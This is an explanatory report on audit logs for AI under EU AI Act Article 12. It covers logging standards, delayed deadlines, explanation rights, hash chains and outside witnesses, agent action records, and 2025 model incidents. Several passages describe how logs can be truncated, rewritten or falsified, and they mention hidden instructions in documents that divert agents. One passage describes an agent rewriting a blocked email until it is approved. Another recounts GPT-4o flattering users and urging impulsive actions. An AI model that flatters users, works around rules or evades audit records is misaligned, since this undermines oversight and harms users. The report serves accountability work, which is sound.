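A typical entry has a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. Under the draft, providers choose which events to log based on risk. Their documentation must justify that choice, explain any limits on logging made for privacy, and specify what the system does if its log storage fills up. The draft acknowledges that nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The first failure of a new kind may well happen, therefore, before anyone has thought to record the relevant event.

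*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists the information the draft requires: error codes and messages, the failed operation, attempts to retry it, recovery steps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit software that breaks down, but a credit model that refuses the wrong person is working normally and produces no error code. The useful part of its log would be the ordinary record of the request and its outcome.

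According to VDE, prEN 18229-1 sets requirements for identifying the events to log, for both kinds of monitoring in Article 12, for the instructions that accompany a system, and for remote biometric identification.

Neither standard is finished. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, an earlier stage. The standards catalogue forecasts publication of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

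### New dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. According to its preamble, late standards and slow preparations in member states made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

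| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, on explanations | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the operative text, shows that systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The private bank's credit model 4.2, which was scoring applicants in March 2026, could therefore run for years without an Article 12 log. The bank would need good version records to show that later versions were not significantly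 different, but it does not have to keep those records while the model is exempt.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside motor vehicles. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law instead, and that the new rules should apply by August 2028. For medical devices and other products still in Section A, the Commission may limit individual requirements, including logging, where the law covering that product gives equal or better protection.

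### The right to an explanation

None of these articles entitles the refused borrower to a reason, but Article 86 allows a person to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

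Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*), but it may have little effect before December 2027 because it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, not just to logging.

In the meantime, people have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which already entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually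 applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right of access against the company's interests.

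The bank could send its refused applicant the complete log entry and still not meet the court's standard, because even a good log is the kind of step-by-step description that the court found inadequate. "With 3,000 more income you would have been approved" is much closer to what the court had in mind, but the bank would need to replay the decision to establish it. The log required by Article 12 also goes to providers, deployers and regulators, while the explanation required by Article 86 goes to the applicant. A company could meet either duty without meeting the other, although it would have difficulty giving a truthful explanation if it had deleted the applicant's data.

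The two rights to an explanation also differ in scope. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank could still argue that its loan officer made the final choice. Article 86 covers any qualifying decision that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, whether or not the decision is fully automated. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may leave it with limited practical impact.

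### An overseer who approves everything

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercises. The paper proposes also recording when authority passed between the system and a person, whether the system's actual role matched its declared one, what happened at each oversight checkpoint, how people corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. It applies the scheme to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

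Suppose loan officer 17, who took four seconds to confirm a refusal, confirms 200 in a row at that pace. An ordinary system log might show only 200 scores. Under the ISO/IEC draft, "manual interventions" trigger an entry, so an officer who never intervenes might not appear at all. Even the minimum log for face recognition would give only the officer's name. The proposed scheme does better because it would show the model's declared role (advising an officer) beside its observed role (deciding every case).

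Officer 17's confirmation of 200 refusals in a row doesn't prove carelessness, because the model may have been right. Suppose 5% of the model's refusals are wrong and a careful officer would catch half of those. The chance that a careful officer confirms all 200 is then 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so officer 17 looks careless. If only 0.5% of the refusals are wrong, the chance is 0.9975²⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the run is almost no evidence of carelessness. The log does not contain the error rate. The four-second timings are better evidence, but an officer who knew they were logged could leave each file open for two minutes before clicking.

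To find out, the bank could slip in ten test applications with planted errors. An officer who catches half of such errors would miss all ten only about one time in a thousand.

The paper's legal claim is less certain than its practical one. Outside biometrics, Article 12 does not mention the human reviewer. Article 14 is a firmer basis, since it requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the output. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log and providing for oversight are different duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. A more detailed trace could supply some of that evidence, but it would also record officer 17's work minute by minute,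 and the GDPR protects the officer as well as the applicant.

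## A proposed audit trail for language models and agents

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail for language models that covers what to log and how to protect the log against later changes. Article 12 leaves both open for most high-risk systems. The design uses a hash chain that links each entry to the one before. Many later proposals for AI agents use the same method, and tests of them have shown that much can be missing from a log even when its chain is intact.

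### What the proposal records

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to the tools an organisation already uses and send an entry whenever something relevant happens. The store layer appends each entry to a protected record. The use layer lets auditors check that record, filter it, compare versions of a system and export the part they need as evidence.

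| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Data | Source, version and licence of each dataset, and how staff filtered it |
| Choice of base model | Name and release, terms of use, intended and excluded purposes |
| Training | Settings, code version, dataset version, saved copies of the model |
| Evaluation | Results, the tests used, known limitations |
| Approval | Who authorised the release, for what purpose and on what conditions |
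| Deployment | When and where the model went live, for which users, with which prompts and settings |
| Operation and change | Data about requests, safety filters triggered, changed settings, incidents and repairs |

Emitters cannot capture committee decisions, so staff enter them by hand as approvals, risk waivers or attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the licence covers the training data. Each entry names the person responsible, gives the reason and any conditions, and points to supporting documents.

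Shared identifiers connect these decisions to the technical events. If an approval carries the same model identifier as a training run and a deployment, an auditor can retrieve all three in chronological order and check whether the approval came before the deployment. A regulator or an industry could require an approval entry before any deployment entry for a high-risk system. If a vendor trains the model and a bank deploys it, the vendor may not want to hand over its log. It can instead publish a signed pointer to an entry, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model's version and a hash of its file.

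Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a small Python library. One component logs training runs in the widely used Hugging Face software, and another logs requests to a running model. Staff use a command-line tool to record approvals, waivers and attestations in the same file. For each request, the library stores hashes of the input and output text and, optionally, a short preview. An auditor could therefore confirm that a transcript obtained elsewhere is genuine, but could not recover the conversation from the audit trail.

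Two invented scenarios illustrate how the proposal would work. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that it does not suit their income. The trail would show which version was live, which prompts and product data it used, and who had approved its release to that group of customers. In the other, a health system finds that follow-up for abnormal test results was late for many patients whose doctors had used an AI assistant to draft their notes. The trail would show when the note templates changed and whether doctors had to review the drafts.

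These are thought experiments, so they show what such a trail would contain but not whether staff would maintain it properly. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would still have to study its other logs and interview employees to learn why the customer received bad advice.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function calculates a digest, the kind of short code that can also identify a model's version. The library uses SHA-256, which produces 64 characters and whose designers intended that nobody should be able to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry covers both the entry and the code before it:

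*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The first entry has no previous hash, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

A toy hash function makes the effect easy to check by hand. It reduces each entry to one number, adds the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 7 as the previous hash. In a hypothetical case, a bank's risk committee approves a chatbot for 400 customers, but the bank releases it to 4,000. Someone later changes the recorded approval to 4,000 to hide the mistake.

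| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation: correct answers out of 1,000 | 912 | 561 | 912 | 561 |
| 2. Approval: customers allowed | 400 | 521 | 4,000 | 721 |
| 3. Deployment: customers reached | 4,000 | 441 | 4,000 | 841 |

The original hash of entry 2 is 521 because 561 + 400 = 961, and 961² = 923,521. If the culprit changes only the number, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 721, which does not match the stored 521. If the culprit also replaces 521 with 721, entry 2 passes, but the hash of entry 3 now comes out as 841 instead of the stored 441. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

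The log's owner can do that because SHA-256 is public and needs no secret key, and a computer can recalculate thousands of entries almost instantly. The new chain of 561, 721 and 841 is as valid as the old one, so only someone who had kept the number 441 could tell that it had replaced another.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the bank removes entry 3, the first two still match. Replaying the chain reveals the deletion only if the auditor has a reliable copy of the latest hash. Without one, Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

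### Outside witnesses and Merkle trees

The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone the log's owner does not control. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, a system for recording agents' permissions, using a log of 600 entries and a checkpoint, held by an outsider, that covered the first 400. The checkpoint revealed the deletion when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but not when Zhou cut it to 550, because it didn't cover the missing entries.

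*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, likewise warns that only an outside copy of the hash can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole record. Whoever holds that copy must be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the protected log on its own systems, everyone still has to trust it. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamps as an option, but their library implements only the chain.

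If a witness stores only the latest hash of a chain, an auditor checking one disputed entry needs every later entry up to that hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the hashes of four entries. The owner hashes *a* with *b* to get *p*, *c* with *d* to get *q*, and *p* with *q* to get a single code called the root, then sends the root to the witness.

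To prove later that the third entry was in the batch, the owner supplies that entry with *d* and *p*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, combines *p* with *q*, and compares the result with the witness's root. The other three entries stay private. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof, so a batch of 1,024 entries needs ten. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

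An owner might also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for customers, each with a valid chain. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has a defence against this. *VCT* (2026), which adapts the idea to chatbot conversations, explains that observers can compare roots they saw at different times and check that the later log only added to the earlier one. Two incompatible histories would fail this check.

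Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested the layers separately on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no successor. Merkle trees detected the changes at all ten. Neither could detect a second version of the log, which the testers found only by comparing it with roots that the recorder had published.

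The Flight Recorder publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. With one root for every 100 entries, the projected cost for 100,000 entries was $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one entry a second, the owner could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. A blockchain is most useful if two organisations have a dispute without having agreed beforehand on a witness they both trust. A bank and its regulator could do without one, since the bank could send the regulator a root every hour.

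### Proving that a secret rule was fixed in advance

Some organisations have good reason not to publish the rules they apply. If a tax authority announced how it selects people for audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid being selected. But if the rule stays secret, the authority could change it after a complaint and claim to have used the new version all along. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for automated decisions by courts, lenders and public bodies. One of its tools is a cryptographic commitment, a published code that ties an organisation to a rule without revealing it.

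In a simple version, the authority hashes the text of its rule together with a long random number and publishes the hash before it makes any decisions. Later it shows the rule and the random number to a court, which repeats the calculation. If the authority has changed a word of the rule, the hashes will not match. Without the random number, someone who knew that a bank's rule was "refuse below" some whole number from 300 to 850 could hash all 551 possibilities and see which one matched the published hash.

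This establishes which rule the authority had fixed, so the court can apply it to the disputed case and check whether the result agrees. The authority can avoid showing the court the rule by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll describes such a method, in a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, for showing that a body validly applied its decision policy while keeping all or part of the policy secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to surveillance orders, which American courts keep secret so that suspects do not find out. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they had done and prove that their actions were consistent.

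Committing to a rule does not make it fair. The bank in the earlier example could commit to model C, apply it faithfully to everyone and prove that it did so, and still give people lower scores for living in one postal district.

Commitments can also protect the people whose details are in a log. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, can replace sensitive details in its log with commitments, so the operator can prove those details later without keeping large amounts of personal data in the log. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain stays valid. The Flight Recorder encrypts each entry under its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. This protection fails if someone obtains the master key for the batch, for instance through a court order.

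These techniques ease the conflict between keeping logs and deleting personal data, though Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR in every case. The drawback is that after erasure, the trail would show that an agent sent an email on 6 March, but nobody could find out what the email contained.

### What agents add

A chatbot's log can be mostly questions and answers. An agent also acts, so an investigator needs to know what it was allowed to do, what it had read and who had asked it to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording eight fields for each action. The examples in this table are for an agent that emails a contract to an outside lawyer.

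| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposes to send contract.pdf to the lawyer |
| Policy evaluation | Rule 7, version 3: external email needs approval |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and the text that person saw |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the mail server |
| Effects | The server accepted the message |
| Context | Hashes of the documents and tool results that the agent used |
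| Code | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and add-ons |
| Delegation | Which agent or person asked for the email, and with what authority |

The context field matters because a document can contain hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task. An investigator who knows which documents the agent had read can look for the source of those instructions. Separate fields also make searching easier. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a particular safety check in one simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct one.

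An agent's own log may not be enough to show that an action was authorised. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a journalist, and the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires prior approval for that recipient and that exact attachment through a separate authorisation server, and the server's log has no such approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, regardless of what the agent recorded. Even a proper approval would not show that the person understood what they were approving.

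A log also needs to record failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has an email blocked, rewrites it, and gets approval on the second try. If the log has only the second attempt, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a detail the log never records, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many events it contains.

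Delegation creates another gap. If agent A passes a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on to fetch private data, a log that records only B's request doesn't show where the task came from. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that every entry identify both the agent that acted and the top-level agent it was working for. A separate entry would record the creation of each sub-agent.

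Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 divides this work between companies. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The agent's developer builds the logging and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The logs should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The deployer adapts the logging to its own setting, protects the logs from tampering and monitors them for problems. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent. This division is sensible, but the deployer is protecting a log that may later be evidence against it, so it would still need an outside witness.

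Under the guidance, developers should also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, an investigator can still establish what an agent did, but would lose possible clues to why.

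The entries are small. The Flight Recorder used 512 bytes for each, compared with 272 for a plain log, so an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would produce less than 2 GB a year. These figures are for simulated events, and the entries contain hashes of the documents the agent read rather than the documents themselves. Keeping copies of the documents for a later replay could take far more space.

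Estimates of the delay vary because they cover different work. The Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds to write an entry. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds to check an action before it ran and record it, and Zhou's equivalent took about 85 milliseconds. All are short compared with the time a language model usually takes to reply.

### Intact logs that are incomplete or false

A valid chain with an outside witness shows that the covered entries have not changed since the witness received the hash. It does not show that the log was complete or that the entries were true when the system wrote them. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot log an action that never reaches it.

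An audit trail can lose entries without anyone acting dishonestly. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a service that allows or refuses each of an agent's tool calls. In five test runs, Shaw crashed the service's database, which was set to confirm each entry before saving it to disk. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. The chain was still valid every time because losing entries only made it shorter.

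With the safer setting, the service saved each decision before answering and refused to answer if it could not. Shaw then put it through 70 runs, most with a fault such as a crash or a full disk, and found no decision among 155,946 requests that had gone out without a record. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the load was light, and on Shaw's laptop the service could handle about 58 decisions a second for each customer. The log also contained 287 requests for which no answer had reached the agent, so an entry that says "allowed" does not prove that the action took place.

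Information can also be lost just before hashing, so that the hash protects an ambiguous record. Zhou found that one component joined the separate parts of a command with spaces. An instruction to delete one file called "old report" would look the same in the log as an instruction to delete two files called "old" and "report".

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the recording software writes something false. An agent's record comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. In each of the 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record.

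The popular harness SWE-agent left things out of its records without any interference. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. With one company's model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing calls. Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues judged only 33 of 365 unaltered records misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

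Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing each record with a separate log of the messages between harness and model worked much better. On a new set of runs, this revealed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

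Zhao proves that an auditor cannot rule out omissions from a log that only the audited party writes. Suppose an agent's log for March shows two emails, both sent with approval. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and left it out. An auditor who has only this log therefore cannot confirm that every email had approval, even if the log has signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but its chain and timestamps can support that only for entries that reached the log.

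Zhao's remedy is a second system that keeps its own record, such as a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through. If the gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log lists three, the auditor knows there is a discrepancy to explain, although a person might have sent the fourth from the same account. The gateway must be outside the control of the people who run the agent, or they could alter both records. It also records only email. If the agent uploaded the contract to a website instead, the gateway's record and the agent's log could match and both omit the leak.

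## Two chatbot faults in 2025: recording which system gave an answer

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an investigator may not know which system produced an answer, because one model name can cover several systems. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT but kept the name GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users. In August and September, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. Both companies later published post-mortems, their own accounts of what went wrong.

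### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the fuller of its two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates by having the model answer sample prompts, rating the answers with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the model began to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

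| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off; none explicitly reported flattery |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to act on the good test results or the experts' vague unease. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

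By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was faulty. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A transcript from that week labelled "GPT-4o" could therefore have come from the old model, the new one, or the new one with altered instructions. While OpenAI was switching versions, two people asking the same question at the same time could have received answers from different models.

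OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes said little about the changes. Its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed. In the second post, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would add tests for flattery and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

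Users can learn from an announcement that a system has changed, but not which version gave a particular answer. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all under the same name.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of the same quality from all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that kept the company from meeting that aim.

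| Fault | Models affected | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, on all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug made the software choose words wrongly | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

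The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, and on Amazon's service it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

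The compiler bug had a longer history. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a different bug in the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The compiled version of a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results.

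Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. It fixed the routing fault on its own servers 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the post-mortem on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This slowed the search because engineers could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic must have had some record of routing, since it later calculated what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers, but it said it lacked a clear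 way to connect complaints with recent changes. A log of the server and software behind each answer would help with that, and engineers could search it without reading anyone's conversation.

### What a version record must hold

For the stray characters and the compiler bug, even a digest of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have been the same for good and bad answers. The cause lay in the software and chips that ran the model. A version record that could distinguish the systems in both episodes would need at least these entries:

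| Entry | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the model file | An update under the same name, as with GPT-4o |
| System prompt | Full text and its digest | OpenAI's overnight change on 27 April |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 4411 | How the software chose among likely tokens |
| Tools | Web search 3.1, memory on | What else the model could read or do |
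| Filters | Safety filter 5, not triggered | Whether another program blocked or replaced the answer |
| Serving software | Versions and settings of the server program and compiler | Anthropic's compiler bug |
| Hardware and route | TPU, long-input server group | The stray characters and the routing fault |

System prompts need as much care as model weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X in 2025 involving a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

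A bank that rents a model can record its own instructions and settings, but only the provider knows the rest of the configuration. Azarang found that no platform recorded the full configuration by default. The provider could attach a digest of it to every answer, which would let the bank tell when two answers came from different systems. If a dispute reached court, the provider could then be asked to produce the configuration that matched the digest.

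### Why a replay can give a different answer

Even a record with all these entries may not be enough to reproduce an answer. One reason is deliberate chance. A model gives each possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

*P(i)* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

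A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature is set to zero. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one small difference can lead to many later ones.

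The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its software may divide up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, which can change how the results are rounded. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which comes first. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although no information passes between them.

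Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the improved version of the new routines took 42. A lender that scores a few hundred applications a day could easily accept that delay, but it would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. The identical answers support Kroll's claim that engineers can make any computer system reproducible if they plan for it, although the new routines guarantee the same result only on the same hardware and software versions.

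An auditor therefore can't treat a failed replay as proof that a record is false. Suppose someone disputes a transcript in which the model wrote "New York City". If each replay has a 0.8% chance of producing those words, the chance that 100 replays all miss them is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. An exact replay on ordinary software would require the provider to have recorded the batch sizes and how the server divided up each request.

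Replay can also fail to reproduce the fault under investigation. Anthropic's compiler bug sometimes appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic suspected that the bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

### How outsiders can detect a silent change

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare its answers with those of a reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the reference model and to the provider, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character or token. Let *a* be the average count for two answers from the reference model, *b* for two from the provider, and *c* for one from each. The test calculates

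*d* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

If both sets of answers come from the same system, *d* should be close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 12 but *c* is only 9, *d* is 6. To see whether chance could explain a value of 6, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and recalculate *d*. If *d* almost never reaches 6 for the random groups, the two sets of answers probably came from different systems.

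In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting altered models, such as ones that stored their weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and the answers from one of its Llama models were about as far from the original as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is one of Together AI's founders and states that the company did not see the research before publication.

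The test works best for open models because anyone can run the published weights as a reference. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, customers would have to compare new answers with ones they had collected before the change. A positive result doesn't show the cause or whether the answers have got worse, and different tests are needed to measure what an update breaks. Rare faults are harder to detect. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from the wrong servers.

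Later methods made constant monitoring affordable. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with an answer, and even slight changes to a model shift these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities. They estimate that a year of hourly checks on one service would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models, and none at OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

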